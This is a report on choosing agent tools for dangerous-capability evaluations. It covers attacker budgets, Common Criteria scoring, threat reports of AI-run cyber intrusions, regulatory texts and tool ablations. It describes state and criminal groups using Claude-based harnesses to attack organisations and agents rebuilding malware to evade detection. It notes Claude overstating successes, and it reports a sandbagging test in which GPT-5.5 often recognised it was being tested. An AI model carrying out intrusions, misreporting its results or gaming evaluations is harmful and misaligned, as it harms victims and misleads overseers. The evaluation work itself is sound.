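The unimproved agent solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt. The best approach within the budget raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. Revising the prompt between attempts worked better than just trying again.

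Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. If every puzzle had the same 58% chance of success and attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise the rate to 82% (1 − 0.42²). Some puzzles are much harder than others, so repetition helps less than this, but still a great deal. An attacker whose target can be reset also benefits from repeated attempts. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, and the researchers found that this usually takes more computing, because the attacker must assemble practice tasks and test each change on them.

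Extra computing could also make the model perform worse. Training it on just 33 successful runs improved its results on puzzles it had not practised. Training it for twice as long made its answers less varied and worsened its results when it was allowed many attempts. An attacker would notice this and stop earlier, so an evaluator should compare several ways of using the computing budget rather than choose one in advance.

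The model is old and the puzzles are easy, so the size of the gain will not carry over to current models. An agent that already solves nearly everything cannot improve by 40%. It is still sound to set a budget, try several ways of using it, and report the best result. The researchers also recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

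The study excluded outside help to isolate the danger from one model, so its result is a lower bound on what the reference attacker could get from that model. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could add web browsing, or rewrite the prompts by hand after reading failed runs, and the reference attacker can do both. To test whether a tool set is complete, an evaluator would need to run the same kind of search with public tools included in the budget.

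### Scoring the equipment an attack needs

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, scores an attack by how much an attacker would need to carry it out. The scheme's official methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), has four ratings for equipment.

| Equipment | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | Readily available, such as a free download or a simple script |
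| Specialised | 4 | Obtainable without undue effort, such as a moderate purchase or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet |
| Bespoke | 7 | Specially made, restricted in distribution, or very expensive |
| Multiple bespoke | 9 | Different bespoke equipment for different steps |

Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists this as the current version, along with corrections that evaluators must apply. May 2026 slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, still show the equipment scale as 0 to 9. The parallel international standard, ISO/IEC 18045 (2026), also has a new edition this year, so a laboratory scoring a real product should check which edition applies.

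The evaluator adds the equipment points to those for time, expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it. For example, an attack scores 8 points before equipment if it takes three weeks (4 points), requires a proficient person (3), relies on public information (0) and needs less than a day of access to the product (1). Standard equipment adds no points, so the attack requires only a "Basic" attacker, the category for totals up to 9. Specialised equipment raises the total to 12, or "Enhanced-Basic", and bespoke equipment raises it to 15, or "Moderate". Misclassifying one tool can therefore make an attack look a category harder than it is.

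An AI agent could lower the score through the other factors. If it cut the work to one week (1 point) and let a layman replace the proficient person (0), the version with specialised equipment would drop from 12 points to 6.

These ratings are hard to apply to rented computing. Eighty H100s would cost about $3.2 million to buy, so they look "very expensive" and hence bespoke. Renting them for a day would cost about $8,600 at the 2025 price, which the reference attacker could afford. The definition of specialised equipment mentions only buying, but the relevant price for an attacker who rents is the rental price.

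Common Criteria also treats equipment as bespoke when distinct steps of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment. The reference attacker might still be able to rent or buy all of it. An evaluator should therefore decide whether to include a tool based on whether a member of the public could get it within the budget and the time, rather than on whether the methodology would rate it bespoke.

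Publishing an attack tool can change its rating. The methodology usually assumes that less skilled attackers make less use of equipment, but it notes an exception for attack tools that others have made easy to use and given away. A program that took experts months to write may be bespoke while they keep it private and standard once they release it. GlobalPlatform's slides show that the smartcard version of the scale scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. This makes sense for software too, because if the first attacker publishes the tool, later attackers don't have to find the attack themselves.

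The total score is less useful for choosing an agent's tools, because a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another. An attack that a layman could complete in a day with bespoke equipment and unlimited access scores 7. An attack that takes a proficient person a month with standard equipment and the same access also scores 7. The reference attacker could carry out the attack that uses standard equipment, but may be unable to get the bespoke equipment for the other. Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. An international standards group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has started a project on applying this kind of scoring to deep learning, the technology behind current AI models.

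The methodology does cover how much the attacker knows about the particular target and how much access to it the attacker can get. An attacker profile should include both, but Zhang's six attributes leave them out.

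## Kinds of tools such an attacker could assemble

An attacker with $18,000 and thirty days can obtain more programs than any evaluator could list by name, so a practical checklist has to list tools by function. Threat reports, which AI developers and cloud companies publish after they catch someone misusing AI, show which functions real attackers have used. Researchers who build hacking agents for legitimate security testing also publish their designs, which show what such an agent needs to work.

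### What attackers have used so far

In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected GTG-1002, a hacking group that it links to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group attacked roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a handful. The group built a harness around Claude Code that broke each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

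The operation "relied overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", according to Anthropic. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses, and testers have released a lot of free software for it. Most of the code the group wrote itself connected such software to Claude, so that the model could run commands on other machines, operate a web browser, analyse code and test suspected weaknesses.

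Unlike GTG-1002, the reference attacker has no state support, but it could still assemble most of the tools that group used. The evidence for "most" is limited, because Anthropic gives no count of the tools and could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic would not have seen any malware of the group's own that was kept on machines Claude never touched.

Later reports describe a more varied mix of tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One Russian espionage group had a full custom toolkit, and its agents rebuilt any program that security software had begun to detect. At the other extreme, a single hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) used a free attack framework and some programs written with Claude's help, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

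AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an individual or small group with low-to-medium skill who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. This attacker also combined free software with AI-written programs. Those programs worked for the attacker's purpose but failed in unusual cases. The attacker mostly gave up on targets that needed more than the simplest automated attack.

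There is also some evidence of AI producing zero-day exploits, the hardest kind of tool to get. These are programs that take advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports the first attacker the company has found with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker without state support has only the tools others have released.

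### Eight functions to check

The table gives eight functions, with the typical way in which an agent fails when it lacks each one.

| Function | What it lets an agent do | How a run may fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Test ideas, process data, write small programs | The agent gives a plausible answer it never checked |
| Finding and reading information | Look up recent or obscure facts, read web pages and images | The agent guesses or relies on outdated facts |
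| Specialist software | Do expert work that the model does badly or slowly alone | The agent tries to do the work by hand and makes mistakes |
| Memory and coordination | Continue long jobs and divide them among several agents | The agent starts well, then forgets what it found |
| Other AI models | Cover the tested model's weak points and check its work | One weak ability ends the run |
| Computing and network infrastructure | Run long or parallel jobs, rehearse, receive replies | The agent has a sound plan but nowhere to carry it out |
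| Accounts and paid services | Use anything behind a login or a payment | The agent stops at the login page |
| Human help | Get a decision, a check or a step that needs a person | The agent pursues a false lead that a person would have dropped |

An evaluator can leave out a function that the attacker could not reach or that would be of no use in the task. For example, an agent that sorts scans on a single computer does not need a network. But the evaluation report should give the reason for the omission, so that readers know it was deliberate.

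### Code, information and specialist software

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the designs of AI agents for penetration testing and sorts their tools into general tools that run code or system commands, security tools that package experts' methods for a particular job, and specialised tools, most of which need a continuous session. Most of the research systems can run code, so evaluators are unlikely to forget code execution altogether.

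Evaluators who include a command line can still supply a poor version of it. One system in the survey offers both a command line that starts afresh each time and one that keeps its state between commands. With only the first kind, an agent that reads parish registers might have to reload a large handwriting model for every page. It could then run out of time halfway through the registers, and the evaluator might record that the agent can't do the job.

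Tests are less consistent about giving agents access to information. Some of the systems in the survey have a separate agent to search outside sources, while others depend on what the model learned in training. Training that ended in spring can't cover a software flaw published in summer, but an attacker can look it up. Evaluators often have a good reason to restrict internet access, as AISI did after agents in its tests took action against real systems. A saved collection of reference documents would restore some of the missing information at much less risk, if it includes the recent material an attacker would find.

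An agent that can fetch a web page may still be unable to read it. Peng and colleagues point out that simple web-request tools can't interpret pages that the browser builds as it runs, and that many sites depend on their visual layout. Some newer agents therefore look at screenshots and click on things as a person would. GTG-1002 gave Claude a browser it could operate, so an evaluation that sets tasks on modern websites but offers only text requests lacks a tool that at least one real attacker had.

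Specialist software is harder to assess from a list, because an agent may be unable to use a program installed on its machine. Most security tools were made for human experts, and their output can be long and hard to interpret. Some require a continuous exchange with the user or open a graphical window, and an agent can't use these if its harness can only send one command and collect one reply. GTG-1002 put its programming effort into connecting the agent to its tools, so the evaluator should confirm that the agent can complete a simple, harmless job with each important program.

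The same check matters outside hacking. A report on a biology or chemistry evaluation should state whether the agent had specialist software for the field and why the developer provided or withheld it.

### Memory, coordination and other models

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job soon produces more than that, so the harness has to select what to keep. Peng and colleagues describe systems that keep a running summary in the model's input, write notes to an outside file or database, or attach each finding to the relevant step of a plan. These methods can also lose information. To save money, one system can shorten any output of more than 30,000 characters to its first and last 3,000, discarding at least 80% of the text. If the important line was in the middle, the agent never sees it and looks careless as a result.

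GTG-1002's harness kept structured notes on what the agents had found and done, so work could resume after a break of days and one human operator could take over from another. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions. The group also ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. People running influence operations also kept instructions in text files, which they reused almost word for word over hundreds of sessions.

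An evaluator who gives one agent one session and erases its notes is therefore testing a weaker setup than these attackers used. The case for memory is stronger than the case for multiple agents, because passing work between agents can lose information, and single agents often did as well as teams in the penetration-testing study's experiments. An evaluation should at least allow both single agents and teams.

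*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers some evidence that coordination makes an attacker more dangerous. The researchers matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The typical account used 16 techniques and GTG-1002 used 30, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had a harness that let the model carry out one stage after another with little supervision. The comparison is not entirely independent, because the researchers' risk score includes how much the model contributed, so an attacker who automates heavily will probably score higher by design.

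A second AI model can help when the first gets stuck. The attacker in the AWS case used at least two commercial services, one to write programs and plan attacks and another for extra advice when the attacker could not get further into a particular network. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report had agents vet the findings of different models.

Checking a model's work is valuable because models still report successes they haven't had. Claude often overstated its results to GTG-1002 and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. In an evaluation, an agent might base the rest of its run on such a mistake and fail, when another model could have caught it early. A test without other models, like Wei and colleagues', covers only attackers who use one model, and nothing in the reports suggests that attackers limit themselves to one.

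### Infrastructure, accounts and people

Besides speeding up the work, rented computing can give an agent a place to rehearse or keep a job running unattended. The Chinese-speaking group tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the products it meant to attack, and it had thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule. An agent without a copy to rehearse on has to get the attack right on the real target the first time, so its score may reflect lack of practice more than lack of ability.

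Many evaluations are deliberately closed off from outside infrastructure. Li and colleagues found that the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed mostly use sandboxes and limit what the agent can do. This finding is only a rough guide to capability tests, because those benchmarks test whether agents behave safely rather than whether they can do something dangerous. A closed sandbox can still contain several machines that communicate with one another and a practice copy of the target. This setup can do much of what outside infrastructure would do, without exposing anyone outside the sandbox.

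An agent in a sandbox also has no accounts on real services, though the evaluator can build imitations of those services. Failure at an imitation login page means little if the attacker would already have an account. It means more if the attacker would have to get one, since some services check identity or limit registrations. The evaluator should specify in the attacker profile whether the attacker starts with an account.

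Access to AI is one of these services, and some attackers steal it. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using other people's AI accounts, and one member of a criminal group used a single stolen account for about three weeks. The price of tokens doesn't limit an attacker who steals access, so an evaluator who wants to account for theft can raise the token budget.

Evaluators can easily overlook people as a tool because they usually want to see what the agent does alone. Anthropic estimates that humans supplied only 10–20% of the effort in the GTG-1002 campaign, but they chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack and made the final decision on which data to take. In one example from Anthropic's report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

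A few minutes of review can save a run in which the agent has misread its results. Anthropic's 2026 report also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of danger, because in several of the worst break-ins a person directed every step. Attacks of that kind should be studied with a human uplift experiment. If the people in an attack only approve steps or discard false findings, a person with the attacker's level of skill can do the same in an agent evaluation, as long as the evaluator records the time spent and what the person told the agent.

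### Who the threat reports leave out

These reports cover only attackers who were caught or at least noticed. AWS knew the details of its case because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and program code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker would have left much less evidence. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented processors also sends nothing to an AI developer that could expose them.

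The companies then publish only some of the cases they find. Guru and colleagues included only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. These reports are therefore a poor guide to how common a tool is. Typical attackers may use simpler tools than the published cases suggest, and the most careful attackers may use tools that nobody has reported.

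Of the 832 accounts, only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another within a victim's network. Evaluators may still need to include tools for that step, since the number could be low because the attackers already had software that did it well, Claude refused, or most of them never got that far. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

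Reports from companies with other sources of evidence can fill some of the gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at organisations that have been attacked, as well as on the use of Google's Gemini models. The investigations can find traces of attackers who used another company's model or no model, but they miss break-ins that nobody notices.

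An evaluator can safely conclude from a threat report that a tool exists and that at least one attacker had it. The evaluator still has to check whether the attacker in the profile could get it too, since a spy agency's use of private software doesn't show that someone who rents tools could obtain it. A tool's absence from the reports is not a good reason to remove a function from the checklist, especially when the attackers who were caught used older or weaker models. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and people with stronger models may find uses for tools that earlier attackers could not exploit.

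### Why product lists go out of date

GTG-1002 had to write its own software to connect Claude to its tools and keep track of the work. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that free, downloadable frameworks did much of the same work, and that several attackers were using those frameworks or versions of them. An evaluator using a list of products copied in November 2025 would have missed this change, while a checklist with an entry for memory and coordination would have needed only a note that attackers no longer had to build the software themselves.

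Individual programs can change even faster. The Russian group's agents kept modifying its malware until security software stopped detecting it, so a description of any one version could soon be obsolete, even though the malware's job stayed the same. Peng and colleagues list more than fifty tools by name, but many overlap, and an evaluator could install them all and still leave the agent with no way to keep notes.

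Lists of functions need revision too, though less often. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fit somewhere in MITRE ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole sequence of attack stages or decides for itself when to change course, because its categories come from attacks in which people did those things. An evaluator who built a checklist from that catalogue alone would cover the steps of an attack but miss the memory and coordination that let an agent move between them.

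## How evaluators choose an agent's tools

An evaluator can use a checklist of functions to identify the tools an agent could have, but which ones it should have depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. If the question is whether this year's model handles parish registers better than last year's, the evaluator can leave out the handwriting-recognition tool, as long as neither model gets it. But the evaluator has to include it to find out whether somebody could use this year's model to turn the registers into a searchable table.

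### Three claims and the setup each needs

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators matches the setup to the claim that the test should support.

| Claim | Setup | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Why the setup is a fair stand-in for the capability |
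| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a few standard ones chosen in advance | What the models shared, and the known limitations |
| A model's safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack by a stated adversary with a stated budget | Which safeguards were on, and how much effort went into the attack |

A fixed tool set suits a comparison because any difference in the scores then comes from the models. Suppose two models attempt the registers with the same tools, without a handwriting reader. Model A can read the scans unaided and completes 33% of runs, while Model B can't and completes 4%. The comparison is fair, and A is the better choice for anyone who has only those tools. But if both models get a handwriting reader, B also reaches 33%. Anyone who took the 4% as a measure of what B can do would underestimate it by 29 percentage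 points, even though the evaluator made no mistake.

The missing item can also be a harness feature. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. A harness without compaction gives every model the same setup, but it lowers the performance of models that depend on compaction.

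Even the ranking can depend on the harness. If two models score 30% and 38% in one harness and 42% and 40% in another, an evaluator who used only the first harness would report that the second model leads by 8 points. The first model leads by 2 points if each is judged by its best score. This is why the playbook allows either a single standard harness or a small group of them. OpenAI thinks it would be ideal to build a harness for every combination of model and task, but considers that impractical for now. If an evaluator does compare models in different, individually tuned setups, the report should call it a comparison of systems.

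A safeguard test examines the model with its protections switched on, so refusals in such a test don't support a claim that the model is unable to do the task. OpenAI warns that a test can miss how serious an attack would be if the attacker has too few resources, and can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is if the budget is too large.

### Codex as a minimum

OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. It wants tests to include "the same agentic interface users are likely to rely on", not just a stripped-down connection to the model. This is sensible for dangerous capabilities too, because the command-line version of Codex is open source and a test with a weaker harness would leave out something the reference attacker can get for free.

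OpenAI's request sets Codex as a minimum, but a general coding agent may lack the specialist software a task requires. An evaluator who ran only Codex would have met the request without showing that the tool set was complete.

OpenAI is also advising others on how to test its own products. It has an interest in the results because a low score on a dangerous task makes a release easier to defend. But its advice tends to raise such scores, which makes it more believable than advice to use a weaker setup would be. A developer may also know things about its model that outsiders would take weeks to discover. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard and adapted harnesses differ by 37 points, which suggests how much that knowledge can affect results.

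The playbook also suggests using the command-line version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, including those of other developers. This use calls for more caution, because those developers may have trained their models to work with different tools, in which case a shared harness from OpenAI would favour OpenAI's models. But a developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. LOCA-bench showed that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's framework than outside it. An evaluator can deal with both problems by running the models in both Codex and a harness that OpenAI had no part in, and reporting both scores.

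OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on how to get the most out of its models. When evaluators need it, they also get access to reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate reasoning. METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, have used the traces since GPT-5. OpenAI provides them mainly so that evaluators can check for deception, but a trace might also show an agent looking for a tool it doesn't have.

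### What official texts require

Evaluators who want a standard that no developer wrote can consult three recent official texts. Only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) clearly sets a standard for how good an agent's tools must be. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such developers, according to their statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

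Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and it lists scaffolding and tools among the things testers can adapt. At minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the way the developer expects people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

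OpenAI's request about Codex fits the condition about expected use. The condition about misuse is closer to completeness because it compares the evaluator with an attacker. But it covers prompts, training and tools together, so a developer could argue that excellent prompts make up for a missing program. It also sets no tolerance, so it's unclear whether a shortfall of 5 percentage points is acceptable.

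The condition also depends on who the misuse actors are, which the developer decides when writing the risk scenario. If the scenario features a hobbyist with a laptop, the developer can meet the condition with a hobbyist's tools. Appendix 3.2 doesn't define these actors in detail. The drafters could have been more specific, because the same chapter defines an outside attacker in detail for its rules on protecting models from theft. That attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks. Their budget is more than fifty times the reference attacker's $18,000.

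The chapter also lists a model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. Appendix 3.4 requires enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, close to the reference attacker's thirty days, but the evaluator also has to design or adapt the test, debug it and analyse the results.

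"State of the art" is hard to apply. The European Commission's text defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers generally accept. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) try to establish what the term means in practice. Even a clear answer would not show whether a tool set is complete, because even the best evaluators could overlook a tool that an attacker has. The condition about misuse actors is therefore the more useful of the two.

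One of the chapter's recitals also lets developers use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This could become circular, because a test with poor tools can't conclusively rule out what an attacker with better tools would achieve. The exception makes sense when other evidence shows that the model is far too weak to pose the risk, for example because a stronger model has already failed with a complete tool set.

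Under another exception, a model doesn't need independent outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The choice of tools matters because the exception bases a conclusion about danger on a comparison. If the new model is no better than the old one without tools but much better at using them, a benchmark without tools would not show the difference. That difference could still disqualify the model under the condition on known differences, but only if someone has tested the new model with tools.

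The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary good practice for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. The announcement mentions neither tools nor attackers, and it says that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. Comments closed on 31 March, but other governments' evaluators were still citing the draft in July.

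Those evaluators belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, does not cover agent evaluations. The network says these raise extra questions about scaffolding and sandboxes, and refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft. It adds that many of the practices in the guidance still apply to agents.

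The International Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator grades them. For a fair comparison, grading should always be the same for every model, but the conditions under which models produce their answers need to be the same only if the purpose of the test requires it. In the register example, every model's table should be graded the same way, even if not every model had the same handwriting reader. The Network asks only for elicitation at a level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, and does not specify how strong the conditions must be to rule out misuse.

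### How developers account for their choices

Developers explain their choice of setup in two kinds of document. Safety frameworks describe what a developer intends to do for all its models, and system cards or evaluation reports describe what it did for one of them. A developer can promise a lot in the framework and report little in the card, so an outsider needs to read both.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks partly on whether a developer's elicitation effort matched the attackers it had in mind. This is hard to judge when a framework doesn't name an attacker, because readers can't tell whether the testers used only the tools available to a student or also those available to a criminal group.

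A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had compared eight developers with the requirements of Appendix 3.2, using one model from each. It notes that Anthropic reported varying the computing available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during tests. Hacking tests had flexible token limits, and Anthropic reported results over five attempts for some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details are useful, but they describe how much computing the model could use rather than which tools it had.

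The comparison also applies the code to companies that have not signed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter, which includes Appendix 3.2. Meta and the three Chinese developers in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Appendix 3.2 is still a reasonable standard for all eight companies.

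### What reports should disclose

OpenAI recommends that a report identify the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and its safeguards. The budget should cover turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. The International Network also wants a record of the settings that testers tried and rejected, and why they rejected them. This record is especially useful for tools, because readers can then tell whether testers tried a missing program and found it useless or never thought of it.

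Where repeated attempts are possible, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $30,000 on average. A tool that raised the rate to 5% would cut this to $6,000, which is less than the $9,000 the reference attacker has for AI services. Because the expected cost is an average, the report should also give the chance of success within the budget.

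The playbook also cites outside reports as examples of useful disclosure, such as AISI's results for different token budgets and METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4. In another, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test in 52% of runs, compared with none in a control condition. Each of these disclosures complicates a headline result, but none explains which tools an agent lacked.

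Neither OpenAI's list nor the network's explicitly includes this. The EU code comes closer. It suggests that developers could show that their results apply outside the laboratory by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For the parish registers, a report could briefly state that the agent had a command line but no handwriting reader, that the attacker in the profile could have obtained one, and that the score is therefore a lower bound for that attacker.

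Publishing the exact programs that made an attack succeed would help the next attacker. The European Commission's text therefore allows developers to publish summaries that omit details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Developers must still keep a detailed description of their evaluations and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A public report can likewise describe tools by function and leave product names to the regulator or an independent reviewer. Readers would still learn, for example, that the agent had no handwriting reader, which is enough to interpret the score.

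Public reports still matter because people other than regulators also act on them. The Box Commons points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results are increasingly used in certification, legal compliance and insurance. An insurer who reads that a model failed a hacking test may have no way to ask what tools the model had.

### Cost, licences, containment and comparability

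An evaluator who knows which tools an attacker could use may still be unable to supply them all. Cost is often the reason, and the evaluation can cost more than the attack. At $3 per million tokens, the price that Zhang gives for Kimi K2.5, a run that produces 100 million tokens costs $300. An evaluator with 20 tasks who runs each one ten times spends:

20 × 10 × $300 = $60,000

That cost covers a single tool set, and comparing four costs $240,000. The evaluator needs enough runs to estimate a success rate, while the attacker has one target and can stop after the first success.

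The International Network recommends small trial runs before a full one. The same evaluator could run each of the four tool sets 20 times on 5 of the tasks for $24,000, then run the best set ten times on each of the other 15 for $45,000. This would reduce the total from $240,000 to $69,000, but 20 runs will reveal only large differences. They would probably be enough to detect a missing handwriting reader, since adding one raises the success rate from 4% to 33%. They could easily miss the effect of a tool that raises it from 10% to 20%, which is an average difference of two successes in 20 runs.

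The final runs should use tasks that played no part in choosing the tools. Otherwise the evaluator may choose tools that happen to suit those tasks. The network suggests using 2 to 5 items for early experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. METR (2024) similarly kept a set of development tasks separate from the test. These percentages can suit small evaluations poorly because, with 20 tasks, a final set of 20% would contain only 4, and one unusual task could change the result a great deal. The network notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, which matters most to small independent evaluators.

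Licences can restrict an evaluator more than an attacker. A licence for one human user might not cover forty agents running in parallel, and a company might refuse to let anyone use its product to simulate a crime. An attacker could ignore the terms or use a stolen copy. An evaluator can ask the seller for permission or find another product that does the same job. If neither works, the evaluator should treat the missing program as a known gap in the tool set.

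Containment can also limit the tools an agent gets. The International Network advises evaluators to turn off internet access where the test doesn't need it, partly because models can look up benchmark answers online. Some useful tools run outside the sandbox. For example, a commercial AI model that the agent can consult runs on another company's computers, so the agent's questions could reveal confidential tasks to that company. An open-weight model inside the sandbox can do the same job more safely, though perhaps less well. The evaluator can estimate any loss in performance by giving both models some harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

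A more complete tool set can also make new results impossible to compare with old ones. If last year's model scored 20% with the old tools and this year's scores 45% with better ones, the 25-point rise combines the effects of the model and the tools. An evaluator can separate these effects by testing both models with both tool sets. If last year's model scores 35% with the better tools, the new model scores 10 points higher when both use them, and last year's 20% understated what an attacker could do with the older model once those tools were available.

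METR did something similar when it expanded its set of tasks and moved its time-horizon tests to new software. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and retested models in the new setup. Repeating old tests costs money, and it is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model. An evaluator facing either problem can keep the old tool set for comparisons and add a separate run with the best available tools, so that the figure used to judge danger doesn't depend on the tools the agent had a year earlier.

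## What experiments show about adding and removing tools

Testing one model with two tool sets keeps results comparable from year to year and shows how much the tools matter. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the measured change holds only for the setup tested. In the parish-register example, removing the handwriting reader lowers the score by 29 percentage points, but by less than 4 if the agent already lacks a date converter.

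### 115 tools against 30

Peng and colleagues surveyed the designs of penetration-testing agents and tested 13 of them, along with two general coding agents, on 22 exercises in breaking into practice websites. All ran on the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, and attempted each exercise twice. A success earned 2 points on an easy exercise, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, and the highest possible score was 130. The best agent scored 88 and the worst 18.

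The researchers ran one harness with 115 tools and again with 30. It scored 58 with the larger set and 55 with the smaller. They attributed the difference to chance, which is reasonable because it amounts to one extra success, 24 in 44 runs against 23. But a comparison this small could also miss a real effect. If every run were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way.

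The agent's behaviour changed more than its score did. With 115 tools, it used specialist security programs more often as the exercises got harder, from 20% of its tool calls on easy ones to 41% on hard ones. With 30 tools, that share stayed below 8% on easy and medium exercises. The agent wrote its own Python programs instead, and their share of its calls rose from 11% on easy exercises to 29% on medium ones. The smaller set still included Python, which could do some of what the removed tools did.

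Peng and colleagues conclude that this substitute isn't good enough for hard exercises, because the agent with 30 tools solved none of them. They may be right, but this is weak evidence, since the agent with 115 tools succeeded in only one of its eight hard runs.

The larger set also caused new problems. In one medium exercise, the agent had a program made for exactly the flaw it faced but never called it, spent most of its turns on general tools, and failed. An attacker who read the log could remove some of the other tools or tell the agent to use that program, so the same 115 tools may be able to achieve more than 58.

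### Simple setups and unhelpful knowledge

The two coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, had only a short prompt and a few general tools, including a command line. They scored 72 and 69, higher than nine of the 13 specialised harnesses. Peng and colleagues think the coding agents did well partly because nothing restricted how the model worked. One specialised harness made the model write a Python script for tests that a coding agent could run with a single command. It also recorded one failed attempt only as "blocked" and discarded the website's reply, which showed what the model needed to change.

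These scores support OpenAI's choice of a coding agent as the minimum setup for outside tests, but they also show why it should be only a minimum. Four specialised harnesses scored higher than both coding agents, beating the better one by up to 16 points. Each coding agent succeeded in one of eight hard runs, while the best harness on hard exercises succeeded in three.

Six of the harnesses included a knowledge base, a store of expert information for the agent to consult. When the researchers removed it, four scores rose (from 42 to 57, 83 to 90, 55 to 61 and 48 to 49) and two fell (from 88 to 84 and 77 to 71). The rise from 83 to 90 came from only two extra successes in 44 runs, so it could easily be chance. The rise from 42 to 57 came from seven extra successes. Based on the logs, this rise probably occurred because examples in the knowledge base had led the agent to try too narrow a range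 of options at login pages, which it often failed to get past.

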